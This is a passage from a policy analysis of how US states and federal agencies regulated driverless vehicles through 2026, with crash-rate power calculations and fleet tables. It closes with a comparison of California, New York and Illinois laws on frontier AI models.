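In September 2026 the federal transportation department issued a national strategy that replaced its AV policy statements going back to 2016. Fischer (2026), in *The Road Ahead for Driverless Vehicles*, expects NHTSA's forthcoming guidance to cover remote operation, software updates, emergency responders and company systems for managing safety. These are the right subjects, but the guidance would come years after the states had to deal with them.

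### A company that declares itself the driver

The Uniform Law Commission, whose members are lawyers appointed by state governments, drafts statutes that it hopes every state will adopt. Its *Uniform Automated Operation of Vehicles Act* (2019) specifies who counts as the driver when no person is driving, a question that Tennessee and Georgia had answered differently.

Under the act, a company called an "automated driving provider" declares to the state that it will be the legal driver of certain vehicles. To qualify, it must have helped develop the driving system, sent NHTSA a safety report or registered with NHTSA as a manufacturer. An owner can register an AV only if a provider has designated it, and an unregistered AV may not use public roads. While the system is driving, the provider is the only legal driver and is responsible for any traffic violation. The state can refuse to recognize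 a provider whose credibility is in doubt, and it can suspend a vehicle's registration.

Suppose a leasing company owns a fleet of robotaxis, a software firm developed the driving system and a contractor runs the depot. If one of the cars runs a red light, a police officer does not have to work out which of the three was in charge, because the software firm has already declared that it was. The state also needs little new administration, since its motor vehicle agency already registers cars.

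The commission drew the idea partly from the states. It cites California's vehicle code and a 2018 Ohio executive order as parallels, along with proposals in Australia and England. It also had the University of Washington Technology Law and Policy Clinic's *Autonomous Vehicle Law Report and Recommendations to the ULC*, which reviewed existing state laws. In its prefatory note, the commission compares how states wrote their laws but not how those laws had worked. It could hardly have compared results, because the act covers vehicles in public use and leaves out testing, and nearly all the states' experience in 2019 was with testing.

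Few states, if any, seem to have enacted the whole act. Buckley and colleagues call it "particularly influential" together with the SAE levels, but they name no state that adopted it when describing the act, and a legal study they rely on still recommended in 2024 that states adopt it. That study's table of state laws has one column for "SAE or UAOVA" terms, so a state with a check mark may use only the SAE terms.

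Part of the problem was that many states already had an AV law by 2019, and their legislatures had to be persuaded to reopen it. Alabama, for example, already had a law when ATPRC's *Uniform Automated Operation of Vehicles Act Implications for Alabama* (2021) compared it with the uniform act. The act also lets states recognize each other's providers, but the first state to adopt it gains nothing from that provision. In *Uniform Law Commission Can Improve Uniform Automated Operation of Vehicles Act*, CEI, a free-market group, praised the act as a major improvement on the commission's first effort but cautioned states against adopting it until the commission fixed two significant problems.

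A much cruder rule, the $5 million insurance requirement, spread further without any help from the commission. Florida and California chose that figure in 2012 on almost no evidence. The same table shows that by about June 2023, eight states and the District of Columbia required that much insurance, or an equivalent, for at least some AVs.

California's notices of noncompliance and Texas's tickets for companies both resemble the Uniform Act's approach. But complaints from California's own police and cities are enough to explain its notices, even without a model law.

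### Guidelines from motor vehicle officials

The American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators is closer to the people who run state AV programs. Buckley and colleagues summarize the fourth edition of its guidelines, from March 2024, which advises states to require permits for testing and for public use, to mark AVs as such on their titles, to license and train remote drivers, and to make the vehicles easy for police to identify, possibly with special lamps. It also suggests that police might have a way to stop an AV.

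The NTSB had asked the association to tell the states about the lessons of the Tempe crash. The 2024 guidelines recommend a permit and a committee to review testing applications. However, NHTSA's model policy had recommended much the same thing 18 months before Elaine Herzberg died in that crash, so the guidelines may simply be repeating the earlier advice.

States are free to ignore the guidelines, and California's DMV dropped its own plan for an indicator aimed at first responders. Buckley and colleagues conclude that many reports have called for states to harmonize their AV rules, but little of that work has advanced. Governments have not decided whether to harmonize around the stricter rules or the looser ones.

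### The District of Columbia goes looking for lessons

The District of Columbia's transportation department paid consultants to ask other governments what they had learned. In the study it published in April 2026, Buckley and colleagues report interviews with four cities (Austin, Phoenix, San Francisco and Seattle), seven states (Arizona, California, Maryland, Michigan, Ohio, Pennsylvania and Virginia) and five companies. The companies were Volkswagen, Uber, the delivery-vehicle developer Nuro, and a shuttle operator and a robotaxi company that did not want to be named.

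The cities mainly answered that no established best practice exists for a city regulating AVs. State law bars most cities from regulating them, so those cities cannot try out rules to see whether they work. The cities wanted states to build a framework with them that others could copy.

They did have practical advice. Robotaxi depots need a lot of land and electricity, and could end up in poor neighborhoods that get the traffic without the service. A driver whose car is bumped by a robotaxi needs a way to get its insurance details. The software should cover every street in the city, including those outside the service area, in case the cars have to leave the area in an emergency. Officials learn this from having the vehicles on their streets, and it would be hard to find in a statute.

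The state interviews were less informative. Officials said they wanted detailed data from companies but had trouble getting anything useful from it. Arizona's answers came from its Commerce Authority, whose job is economic development, and Virginia's from a regional transportation authority in Richmond. Virginia had no formal AV rules and hoped to align its future ones with those of its neighbors, including the District of Columbia, which was also looking for another jurisdiction to follow.

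The study describes its three model states, California, Pennsylvania and Ohio, as among the most advanced in regulating deployment. But most of its material on Pennsylvania and Ohio concerns testing, while the District wants rules for commercial service.

Pennsylvania's rules still contain some ideas worth copying. A company that wants to test in school zones, in work zones or on snow must submit a safety case for each. It also reports how often its vehicles encountered those conditions, which California's disengagement reports never included. Pennsylvania can suspend a company's testing if another vehicle running the same driving software is in a crash that kills or seriously injures someone, even if the crash happens in another state. Few rules anywhere let a state respond so directly to events elsewhere.

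The study also shows how quickly such lessons become outdated. The consultants did their interviews between August and October 2024. By the time the District published the results, California was adopting its final rules. The study described an earlier draft that still included disengagement reports, so an official who copied that section would have adopted a requirement that California had just dropped.

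It is also unclear how much the study, which makes no recommendations, influenced the District's bill. The study's account of the three model states includes neither the bill's cap on vehicles nor its mileage tax. The closest precedent it mentions is a per-mile fee on empty vehicles that Virginia was still considering, so there was no evidence yet of how such a charge had worked. According to the Eno Center, companies told the council in July 2026 that the cap and the tax could hold back the industry.

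### What companies said about choosing markets

The five companies told the consultants that they were short of money and had to reach paying customers quickly. They looked for strong demand for rides or deliveries, good roads and signals, manageable weather, and a public willing to accept some risk. They said they especially valued predictable regulation, whether strict, as in California, or light, as in Texas. Because entering a market is so expensive, companies fear a later rule that could wipe out their investment.

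This complicates the idea of forum shopping, because it suggests that a strict state can keep its industry if its rules stay stable. It also poses a problem for regulatory learning, because a government that learns has to change its rules when the evidence changes, and to a company that can look like instability. California's permit holders have been through three major sets of rules since 2014, and Waymo has kept growing there, so the fear of instability may be somewhat exaggerated. The companies also said that they would give low priority to a region whose rules were too expensive, but they had an incentive to say this to a government that was about to write rules.

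The District is unusually attractive because members of Congress could ride in the vehicles there. One suggestion was to create a special demonstration zone for these rides. But companies expected to keep their depots outside the District and license the cars in Maryland, Virginia or another state where they already operated. They would then be forum shopping for registration while their cars drove on the District's streets.

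### The SELF DRIVE Act

The House passed its first AV bill, the SELF DRIVE Act, in September 2017. Low lists its four main parts: broader federal preemption, updated vehicle standards, exemptions from those standards and a federal advisory council. Groups representing state governments sent letters while the House was considering the bill. The Uniform Law Commission thought the House bill and its Senate counterpart would have expanded preemption "ambiguously." Neither bill became law, and a later version also failed.

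Representatives Bob Latta, a Republican from Ohio, and Debbie Dingell, a Democrat from Michigan, released a new draft bill in January 2026. Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles* reports that NHTSA would have until September 30, 2027 to issue a standard requiring a safety case for each version of a company's driving system. The company would have to explain, among other things, how the system detects pedestrians, school buses and emergency vehicles and how it reaches a safe stop. It would certify its own safety case without a regulator's prior approval and give it to NHTSA on request.

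The bill would also create a national data repository that would replace the federal crash-reporting order. Companies would report serious crashes and, for at least five years, the miles their systems drove each quarter. States and cities could use the data but could not demand crash reports that the repository already covered.

In return, a state could not prohibit, even in part, the sale or introduction of an AV if the manufacturer had developed a safety case.

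Dingell withdrew her sponsorship before the first vote and voted no on February 10, when a House subcommittee advanced the bill 12 to 11. She still expected Congress to agree on a bipartisan law. According to Smart Cities Dive (2026), opponents objected to the preemption and to weak reporting requirements. Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety had complained at an earlier hearing that companies would not have to submit safety cases routinely. Representative Lori Trahan wanted more data on unexpected stops and their effect on first responders, and cited the power cut that stranded Waymo's cars in San Francisco.

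Trahan was asking for data that California's utilities commission already collected. According to Sidley, the federal repository covers crashes and mileage, so it would not fill the gap that California had most clearly discovered from its own experience.

### Trucks in the highway bill

Legislation on driverless trucks got further. On May 22, 2026, the House transportation committee voted 62 to 2 for the BUILD America 250 Act, a five-year, $580 billion bill to fund roads and transit. It contains the first federal framework for driverless trucks that cross state lines. Peters, Fischer and Little (2026) describe its provisions in *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles*, although the headline is premature, since only the committee had voted.

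The transportation department would have two years to write a standard requiring a manufacturer to show, through a safety case, that its truck is at least as safe as one with a human driver. A person would have to be on board when a vehicle carried hazardous materials or mostly children. Anyone who drives a truck remotely, or stands ready to take over, would need the proper license and have to be in the United States. Time spent monitoring a truck would count toward the legal limit on driving hours. A committee of companies, unions, police, insurers and others would advise on further rules, such as how many trucks one remote worker may handle.

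The bill would also allow warning beacons mounted on the cab. This small change is practical because a driverless truck that breaks down has nobody to put out warning triangles.

This package did not include the SELF DRIVE Act. In August, the Eno Center thought Congress was unlikely to pass rules for driverless passenger cars in the current session, partly because neither party had settled its position on jobs or preemption.

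The truck framework has stalled along with the rest of the highway bill. Congress missed its September 30 deadline and extended the existing programs to December 11 (Obando (2026), in *Infrastructure contractors dodged a funding cliff, but another looms on Dec. 11*). Democrats then won the House in November. Transportation for America, a group that wants less spending on highways, asked the new majority to drop the bill (Davis (2026), in *Bury the BUILD Act and start over in 2027*). Rick Larsen, who is likely to chair the committee, has said he will not start from scratch. Critics say the bill would clear the way for untested AVs (Wilson (2026), in *Petitions Push Democrats to Ditch Dangerous New Transportation Bill*).

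As of early December 2026, none of these bills is law. Any that Congress does not pass by early January will lapse, and members will have to reintroduce them. Larsen's remark suggests that the truck framework is more likely to return in roughly its present form than the SELF DRIVE Act, which barely passed a subcommittee.

### NHTSA's rules of 2026

NHTSA can act without a new law, and in 2026 it did so in two ways. One was to start removing requirements that make little sense without a human driver. Its June measure on brake pedals was a proposal, according to Law360's *NHTSA Floats Rule Nixing Brake Pedals In Autonomous Vehicles*, and the brake standard was still on Fischer's September list of unfinished rulemakings. NHTSA is also reviewing rules on mirrors, windshield wipers and displays.

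The other effort concerns how the vehicles drive. Jonathan Morrison, who heads NHTSA, wants to define "behavioral competencies" for AVs, and tests to measure them, before President Trump's term ends in January 2029. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) connects the plan to recent failures. Besides its trouble with school buses, Waymo had recalled thousands of cars and suspended freeway service after some drove through construction zones at speed. Fischer reports that NHTSA is preparing a preliminary notice, which comes before a formal proposal.

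On July 30 NHTSA also announced a three-year, $5 million consortium with an SAE affiliate to develop performance standards. The consortium's stated aim, as quoted by the Eno Center, is a single national standard that would "eliminate the patchwork regulatory landscape." The campaign group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety responded that a consortium was no substitute for binding rules.

Complaints that AVs interfere with first responders have gone further than any other local complaint, reaching both NHTSA and Congress. In July NHTSA told companies that AVs endanger the public if they cannot deal safely with emergency crews (Law360's *NHTSA Says AVs Must Stop Interfering With First Responders*). Later that month Representative Kevin Mullin, a California Democrat, introduced a bill that would require NHTSA to set minimum standards for these encounters. It seems to be the bill that San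 Francisco's mayor backed.

### Which provisions came from the states

| Federal proposal | Nearest precedent | What the sequence suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Safety case | Nuclear, maritime and aerospace practice; Pennsylvania's smaller safety cases for testing | Borrowed from engineering; no state had results from using one for commercial service |
| Crash and mileage repository | Federal crash-reporting order; California's mileage reports | Fills a gap in the federal order with something California had long collected |
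| Competence around school buses and work zones | Waymo's failures on the road | A response to the failures, not to any state's rule |
| Person on board for hazardous loads | California's ban on driverless trucks carrying them | California's final rule was less than a month old |
| Remote truck staff in the United States | Senate hearing on robotaxi staff abroad | Probably a response to the hearing |
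| Standards for dealing with first responders | San Francisco's records; California's 2024 statute | A local lesson that reached Congress |
| No brake pedals | Federal standards written for human drivers | A federal problem from the start |

Only the first-responder bill has a reasonably clear link to a state's experience. Even in that case, federal lawmakers learned only about the problem. California's solution took effect in July 2026, the same month Mullin introduced the bill, so nobody could have known whether it worked.

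Federal officials have generally learned from what the cars did, not from how state rules performed. They don't need state rules to differ for this, because NHTSA can learn about failures in every state from crash reports, defect investigations and recalls. The states still mattered as places where the cars could drive. Without Arizona, California and Texas, there would have been far fewer failures to study and far fewer miles of successful driving.

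### The argument over preemption

Supporters of a national law say that companies cannot build one vehicle for fifty sets of rules. The problem is worst for trucks, which are most useful when they cross state lines. Hilary Cain of the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which represents carmakers, told the January hearing that national standards would also help the United States compete abroad. A better argument is expertise, since most states don't examine driving software at all and NHTSA already regulates the safety of every other part of the car. All the companies in the District's study expected NHTSA to write the national safety rules.

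Opponents answer that states and cities run the roads. Buckley and colleagues warn that broad preemption could keep local agencies from dealing with practical problems as the vehicles arrive. The transportation department's September strategy does not change the existing division of authority. It treats federal and state roles as complementary, since a traffic violation recorded by state police may also be evidence of a defect for NHTSA to investigate.

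The effect of limiting state rules depends on what would replace them. The SELF DRIVE Act would limit state power once a company had a safety case, before any regulator had judged whether it was a good one. Sidley doubts that the safety case requirement would be easy to enforce. Federal vehicle standards must be "stated in objective terms," but the bill's test is whether a system responds "appropriately" to whatever is "likely" to be present. If NHTSA found a safety case inadequate, the company could argue that the finding was subjective. NHTSA may not have measurable tests of driving until 2029.

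It is also unclear how much authority states would keep. Sidley thinks the bill would override many permit and testing requirements but might let states regulate vehicles already in use, for example by revoking an existing license. California's suspension of Cruise was one such action. But the power to revoke a permit is of little use if a state can no longer require one, and courts would have to decide each case. According to the Eno Center, the truck framework would also let the federal truck-safety agency displace state laws it found stricter than its own, which could include California's requirement of a million miles of testing.

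A federal minimum that states could exceed would avoid some of these problems. It would protect people in states that cannot review a safety case, and let California keep requiring permits. But companies would still face different rules in different states, which is what they most want Congress to end.

States would probably lose fewer lessons to preemption than the states-as-laboratories argument implies, because they have so rarely collected records that would let anyone compare their rules. The more serious loss would be a second regulator able to act when the first does not. The SELF DRIVE Act would provide crash and mileage figures in the same form for every state, which those comparisons have lacked. But it would also override many of the differences between state rules that researchers could have used those figures to test.

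## What the driverless-vehicle cases have in common and where they differ

States have sometimes changed their AV rules because of evidence, mostly from their own roads. Almost none of the evidence came from comparing one state's rules with another's.

| Case | What governments tried | What people observed | Who changed a rule because of it | Reading it best supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First laws, 2011–13 | Definitions, licensing and insurance for test cars | Very little driving; a definition that might have covered ordinary cars | Nevada, which adopted wording close to Florida's | Learning how to draft, alongside competition for an industry |
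| Florida and Nevada rewrites, 2016–17 | Fewer conditions on testing and service | No documented problem with the old conditions | Nobody | Possible race to the bottom |
| Uber in Arizona, 2016–18 | Testing without an application | A death that federal investigators reconstructed in detail | Pennsylvania | Forum shopping by Uber; learning by Pennsylvania |
| California's disengagement reports, 2014–26 | A yearly public count for each company | Figures that could not rank companies | California, after companies objected | Learning at home, mixed with lobbying |
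| Stalled cars in San Francisco, 2021–26 | Driverless service with no duty to report blocked roads | Cars in the way of traffic and fire crews | California's legislature, CPUC and DMV | Learning at home |
| Cruise, 2023–26 | A permit the state could suspend | A company's incomplete account of a crash | Probably California, though the DMV gave general reasons | Learning at home, with an unplanned benefit for Texas |
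| Texas, 2017–26 | No permit, then a light one | Few state records | Texas acted, but published little about why | Counts against a race; learning unproven |
| Heavy trucks, to 2026 | A ban in California, open roads in Texas | Developers tested elsewhere; driverless freight began in Texas | California lifted its ban, but not because of results in Texas | Forum shopping and some competition |
| Model laws and federal advice, 2016–26 | Shared wording and procedures | Nothing about which rules worked better | Some states borrowed terms and permit steps | Emulation |
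| District of Columbia, 2024–26 | Waiting while studying other places | Practical advice from cities, little about results | Nobody yet | Free riding that may turn into learning |

What governments learned about safety, they learned from failures. No state recorded relaxing a requirement because it had measured how safely companies drove under it. The evidence also tended to come from outside the permit systems: federal investigators in Tempe, firefighters in San Francisco and school bus cameras in Austin.

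Pennsylvania is the only state known to have written a safety rule because of a failure in another state. It had an unusually direct interest because the company involved had its self-driving unit in Pittsburgh. Other states could read the investigation of that failure but had less reason to act on it.

Part of the contrast between California and Texas may come from how each state documents its decisions. California's DMV has to publish a reason for each change to its regulations, while a Texas legislator can add a permit system to a trucking bill with almost no explanation, so Texas may have learned more than its records show.

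### Why crash rates could not rank the states' rules

If strict rules make AVs safer, AVs should crash less per mile in states with strict rules. Serious crashes are still too rare for a reliable comparison.

Suppose companies drive the same number of miles in two states, and the true crash rate in one is double the rate in the other. About two thirds of the crashes would then happen in the state with the higher rate, compared with about half if the rates were equal. Researchers therefore need enough crashes to tell a share of two thirds from a share of one half.

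By convention, they accept a 5% chance of finding a difference that does not exist (the significance level) and want an 80% chance of detecting one that does (the power). On the normal curve, those choices correspond to 1.96 and 0.84 standard deviations, which gives:

*N* = [(1.96 × √(1/2 × 1/2) + 0.84 × √(2/3 × 1/3)) ÷ (2/3 − 1/2)]² = [(0.98 + 0.40) ÷ 0.167]² ≈ 68

A two-to-one split means roughly 46 crashes in one state and 23 in the other. An exact test would need a few more crashes. Dividing 23 by the safer state's crash rate gives the miles that companies must drive in each state.

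For human drivers, NHTSA's *Overview of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes in 2024* (2026) counts 36,297 fatal crashes and about 1.68 million injury crashes over 3.29 trillion miles. Waymo publishes its own crash rates for 271 million miles driven without a human driver through June 2026. For minor collisions, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) analyzes the figures Waymo reported to the CPUC for the third quarter of 2026.

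| Crashes counted | Rate per million miles | Miles needed in each state |
|---|---|---|
| Fatal, human drivers nationwide | 0.011 | 2.1 billion |
| Serious injury or death, Waymo | 0.011 | 2.1 billion |
| Any injury, human drivers nationwide | 0.51 | 45 million |
| Any injury, Waymo | 0.67 | 34 million |
| Any contact, Waymo in California | 6.0 | 3.8 million |

Waymo's injury rate is higher than the national rate for human drivers because the two rates count different things. Waymo's rate includes every alleged injury, and its cars drive in dense cities. The national rate includes only crashes in police reports, covers all kinds of roads, and counts a two-car crash once, whereas Waymo's method would count each car. Waymo estimates that human drivers in the areas where its cars run have a rate of 3.77, more than five times Waymo's own.

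By June 2026, Waymo had driven about 150 million miles without a human driver in California, 92 million in Phoenix and 21 million in Austin. A comparison of fatal crashes would require 2.1 billion miles, and California's total is about 7% of that. Waymo drove 33.3 million miles in California in the third quarter, and at that pace driving the full 2.1 billion would take nearly 16 years. It would take longer in Arizona and Texas, where the fleets are smaller.

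The wait would be longer if roads became safer. NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* reports a death rate of 1.02 per 100 million miles for the first half of 2026, down from 1.19 in 2024. At the newer rate, each state would need about 2.4 billion miles. If AVs kill people half as often as human drivers do, that requirement doubles. Waymo's record suggests that its cars are in serious-injury crashes at most half as often as human drivers, since they had been in only about three crashes that seriously injured or killed someone.

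Injury crashes are common enough to compare between states. California and Arizona have each passed 34 million miles, enough for researchers to detect whether one state's injury-crash rate is double the other's. Waymo's published rates imply about 113 injury crashes in California (0.76 per million miles) and 52 in Phoenix (0.56 per million miles). Arizona looks safer, but the difference falls just short of statistical significance.

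But human drivers also have far fewer injury crashes in Phoenix. California looks better when Waymo is compared with human drivers in the same areas. Waymo's rate was 71% lower than theirs in Phoenix and about 84% lower in California, weighting its two markets there by mileage. Those two markets had the largest and smallest gaps, with Waymo's rate 90% below the human rate in San Francisco and 65% below it in Los Angeles. Phoenix, Austin and Atlanta fell in between. San Francisco and Los Angeles are under the same state rules, so those rules cannot explain the difference between them. A smaller difference between two states is therefore poor evidence about their rules.

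Looking for a doubling would also miss smaller effects that matter. Cutting injury crashes by a fifth would be a good result for a permit system, but by the same formula, detecting that cut would take about 630 crashes and 420 million miles in each state, which is more miles than Waymo had driven in the whole country.

Counting minor collisions would give an answer much faster, since Waymo drives 3.8 million miles in California in about eleven days. But the CPUC counts any contact, and in 41% of the vehicle collisions that Waymo reported to federal regulators, each vehicle's speed changed by less than 1 mile per hour. Minor collisions in a state could therefore fall without any drop in injuries.

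### Problems that more driving would not solve

Waymo runs much the same software everywhere. Its June 2026 recall over construction zones covered nearly 4,000 robotaxis (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*), roughly its whole national fleet.

When a company uses the same software in several states, comparing those states can hide the benefit of a good rule. Suppose California's reviewers press Waymo to fix a fault, and the company also sends the fix to its cars in Phoenix and Austin. Crash rates fall in all three places, and California's permit requirement looks no more effective than Arizona's lack of one. Strict rules could produce a difference between states only through what a company does locally, such as choosing roads and operating hours or working with the fire department.

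States also did not adopt their rules at random. California wrote rules about stalled cars after such cars had caused trouble on its streets. A researcher who compared states could find strict rules where there had been the most trouble and wrongly conclude that the rules caused it. Companies choose where to operate, and they have favored cities with mild weather. Waymo notes that its crash data include no appreciable snowfall, so its miles in Phoenix will not show whether a state needs special rules for winter.

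Researchers can correct for some differences between roads. Waymo, for example, adjusts its human benchmark to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It cannot adjust the benchmark for time of day, even though crash rates are generally higher late at night, because the mileage data for human drivers are annual averages.

Road deaths also rise and fall for reasons unrelated to AVs. According to the National Safety Council's *Traffic Fatalities Down Slightly in First Half of 2026*, they rose 14% in California and fell 14% in Nevada. California adopted its new AV rules midway through that period, so a simple before-and-after study would mix the effect of the rules with the effects of other changes on the state's roads.

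With so few deaths, one unusual case can change a ranking. In August 2026 a car in Dallas hit a man and knocked him into a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car* (2026). A count of fatal AV crashes could include this one under Texas, but it is hard to see what the state's permit law had to do with it.

### Where the fleets are

The largest robotaxi fleets are in California, even though Texas, Arizona and Florida have lighter rules. This suggests that light rules are not what companies want most. *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026) reports Bloomberg's estimates of Waymo's fleet at the start of September 2026.

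| State | Waymo robotaxis by metropolitan area | State total |
|---|---|---|
| California | San Francisco over 1,200; Los Angeles over 900; San Diego dozens | Over 2,100 |
| Arizona | Phoenix over 500 | Over 500 |
| Texas | Austin over 300; Dallas 100; Houston over 50; San Antonio dozens | Over 450 |
| Florida | Miami over 200; Orlando over 50; Tampa dozens | Over 250 |
| Georgia | Atlanta over 200 | Over 200 |
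| Tennessee | Nashville over 100 | Over 100 |
| Colorado | Denver dozens | Dozens |

More than half of Waymo's cars were in California, the state with the most demanding rules, probably because it had enough riders to make the paperwork worthwhile. Waymo had roughly seven cars per square mile of service area in Los Angeles and between three and four in San Francisco, compared with two in Austin and fewer than two in Phoenix.

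Waymo also kept expanding after California tightened its rules. Hubbard found that the area in Waymo's reports to the CPUC grew from five counties to 18 in the third quarter, the first full quarter under the new rules, and that its mileage in the state was nearly double that of a year earlier. These figures overstate some of the growth, though there is no sign that Waymo is leaving. The CPUC approved the larger area in August, and Waymo said it would expand into it gradually. Nearly half the miles had no passenger aboard, and total rides for the quarter were 3% below the previous quarter's, despite a record September.

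The evidence for forum shopping looks stronger if one counts markets instead of cars. Half of the 14 metropolitan areas are in Texas and Florida, where starting service takes less time with regulators and a company can open in several cities under one light state law. Rules seem to affect where a company goes next more than whether it stays in a market it already knows, so the size of the California fleet does not show that rules are unimportant to companies.

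Waymo is also an unusual company to judge by, because its years of experience with California's agencies and its rich parent company probably make compliance cost less per ride than it would cost a newcomer. Tesla chose Austin for its first robotaxi service. Truck developers built their businesses in Texas while California banned their vehicles. The trucks are the clearest case of rules deciding location, because the ban left developers no way to operate them legally in California.

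Outright prohibition probably also explains some of the gaps in robotaxi service. New York, Chicago and Boston are large, dense markets without Waymo service. The table of state laws in the study by Buckley and colleagues lists New York, Illinois and Massachusetts as allowing only testing in about June 2023. Companies seem willing to accept conditions on their service in a good market, but they cannot sell rides where the law forbids it.

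### Which way the rules moved

In a race to the bottom, rules should get looser as more states compete. That describes 2016 and 2017 fairly well. Florida dropped its conditions on testing, Nevada cut back its DMV's authority over safety standards, and Texas passed a law that required no permit and barred its cities from adding rules.

After that, states mostly tightened their rules. In 2018 Arizona began asking for written assurances about cars with nobody inside, and Pennsylvania published its first testing guidance. California let driverless cars onto its roads that year, but under new permits. The changes since 2024 have been stricter still. California began requiring reports of stopped cars and a safety case, and gave companies duties toward first responders, while Texas began requiring an authorization that it can suspend. California also loosened its rules on trucks, however, and replaced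 disengagement reports with other reports.

No state had a law allowing driverless deployment in 2010, and MultiState counted 26 that allowed it in full in April 2026. This increase does not by itself show that states loosened their rules, because many of them had no AV law before, and a statute permitting driverless cars did not weaken any rule if nothing had forbidden them. If states were competing to loosen their rules, the competition would appear in the conditions they attach to permission, but those conditions have become stricter in the states with the largest fleets.

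This evidence doesn't show why most states that allow deployment have kept their conditions light. These states have little or no driverless service and have had no particular reason to revisit their laws. Some may prefer light conditions, while others may be afraid to tighten them before their neighbors do, in which case a race to the bottom would already have happened. Texas did tighten its law, but with support from large companies. California's rules for cars are better evidence that a state can add rules the industry dislikes, although few other states could count on companies to stay.

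### Procedures traveled further than safety thresholds

States have borrowed a good deal from each other in running their AV programs. They define autonomous vehicles in roughly the same way, and many ask the company to certify in writing that its vehicle can obey traffic law and stop safely.

Four states with very different attitudes to regulation also ask for much the same plan for emergency crews. California has required a version since 2018 and Texas since its 2025 law. Buckley and colleagues report that Maryland builds emergency plans into its testing permits, and that Pennsylvania asks how crews can identify and secure the vehicle, free people trapped inside, fight a fire and tow it away. It is unclear whether the states learned from each other, because any fire chief could have drawn up Pennsylvania's list. Nobody has published evidence that the plans help crews clear a scene faster.

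States have not reached the same agreement on how much to require. The 2023 table shows that Oklahoma and Pennsylvania required $1 million of insurance, Alabama and Louisiana required $2 million, and eight other states required $5 million for at least some AVs. It lists no special figure for Florida, which was the first state to choose $5 million.

Requirements for test experience vary even more. Pennsylvania requires a safety driver to complete 200 hours with the system engaged and a second person in the car before working alone, and at least 100 of those hours must be on public roads. The state adds 30 hours at night and 30 in bad weather for anyone who will test in those conditions. California instead requires the company to complete 50,000 miles at each stage for an ordinary car. No state has shown that a higher or lower figure would change crash risk.

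A single incident can reveal a missing procedure. For example, if firefighters cannot reach anyone who can move a car, the state needs a phone line. Choosing between 50,000 and 100,000 required test miles takes far more data, because states would have to compare crash rates under both requirements, and for fatal crashes that takes billions of miles. States could have shared more of their data and still not had enough to decide.

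Pennsylvania's response to the Tempe crash is a partial exception. Its guidance on a second person in the car was a safety requirement, and one death was enough to justify it because investigators had worked out what the safety driver was doing in the minutes before the impact. A detailed investigation can sometimes replace statistics by showing how a crash happened. The Tempe investigation could show that one inattentive person was a weak safeguard, but not whether 200 hours of experience would make a safety driver safe enough to work alone.

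## State laws on general-purpose AI since 2024

State legislatures took up general-purpose AI soon after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* (2025) counted 210 bills in 42 states in 2025 that could affect how companies develop or use AI. By December 2026, three states had passed laws on the most powerful models. Colorado had replaced a broad law on AI decisions that had not yet taken effect, and Utah was letting AI systems prescribe medicine under temporary exemptions from state rules.

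These laws have had little time to produce results. So far, states have made most of their changes to them before anyone could observe how the rules worked.

### What California kept from a vetoed bill

A frontier model is one of the largest and most capable AI models of its day. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by Senator Scott Wiener that would have put duties on developers of these models, on the companies that rent them computing power and on outside auditors. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Washington research group CSIS, counts the "kill switch," a duty to be able to shut a model down completely, among the bill's most controversial provisions.

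Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He objected that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. He also asked a group of experts for a report on frontier AI policy. In the report, published in June 2025, they favored transparency, outside evaluation of models and protection for whistleblowers.

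Wiener rewrote another bill, SB 53, around that report the following month, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. California Assembly analysts called it "much narrower than its predecessor." Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. Large developers must report critical safety incidents to the state and publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks, which the law defines as those that could kill more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident.

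The kill switch and the duties on computing companies disappeared. Legislators added a requirement for outside audits in July 2025 but removed it before the final text.

SB 1047 never took effect, so California had no evidence of how its provisions would have worked when it wrote SB 53. Wiener did learn from the veto what the governor would sign. SB 53 doesn't address Newsom's stated objection, since it still covers only models trained with enormous amounts of computing power and now reserves its main duties for companies with large revenues. An early version of SB 53 would have let the attorney general propose covering smaller developers, but the legislature dropped that provision.

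### New York and Illinois build on California's text

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, three months before Newsom signed SB 53. It used SB 1047's thresholds for large models and added a lower one for distilled models, which are smaller models trained on a larger one's outputs. CSIS thinks the legislators were worried about DeepSeek, a Chinese company that had released a cheap and capable distilled model that January.

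Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. In her memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected to broad obligations "without adequate specificity." The amendments, which she signed in March 2026, replaced much of the act's text with language from California's law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Illinois passed its own version, SB 315, in 2026.

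| | SB 1047, California (vetoed) | SB 53, California | RAISE, New York, 2025 text | RAISE as amended | SB 315, Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10²⁶ training operations and $100 million in computing; some cheaper modified models | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over 10²⁶ operations and $100 million; distilled models from $5 million | As in SB 53 | As in SB 53 |
| Company revenue that triggers the main duties | None | Over $500 million a year | None | Over $500 million | Over $500 million |
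| Deadline for reporting an incident | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | Accounts differ |
| Maximum fine | 10% of the computing cost of training, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Outside audit | Every year | Optional, but the developer must disclose whether it used one | In the first version, later removed | Same as SB 53 | Every year from 2028 |

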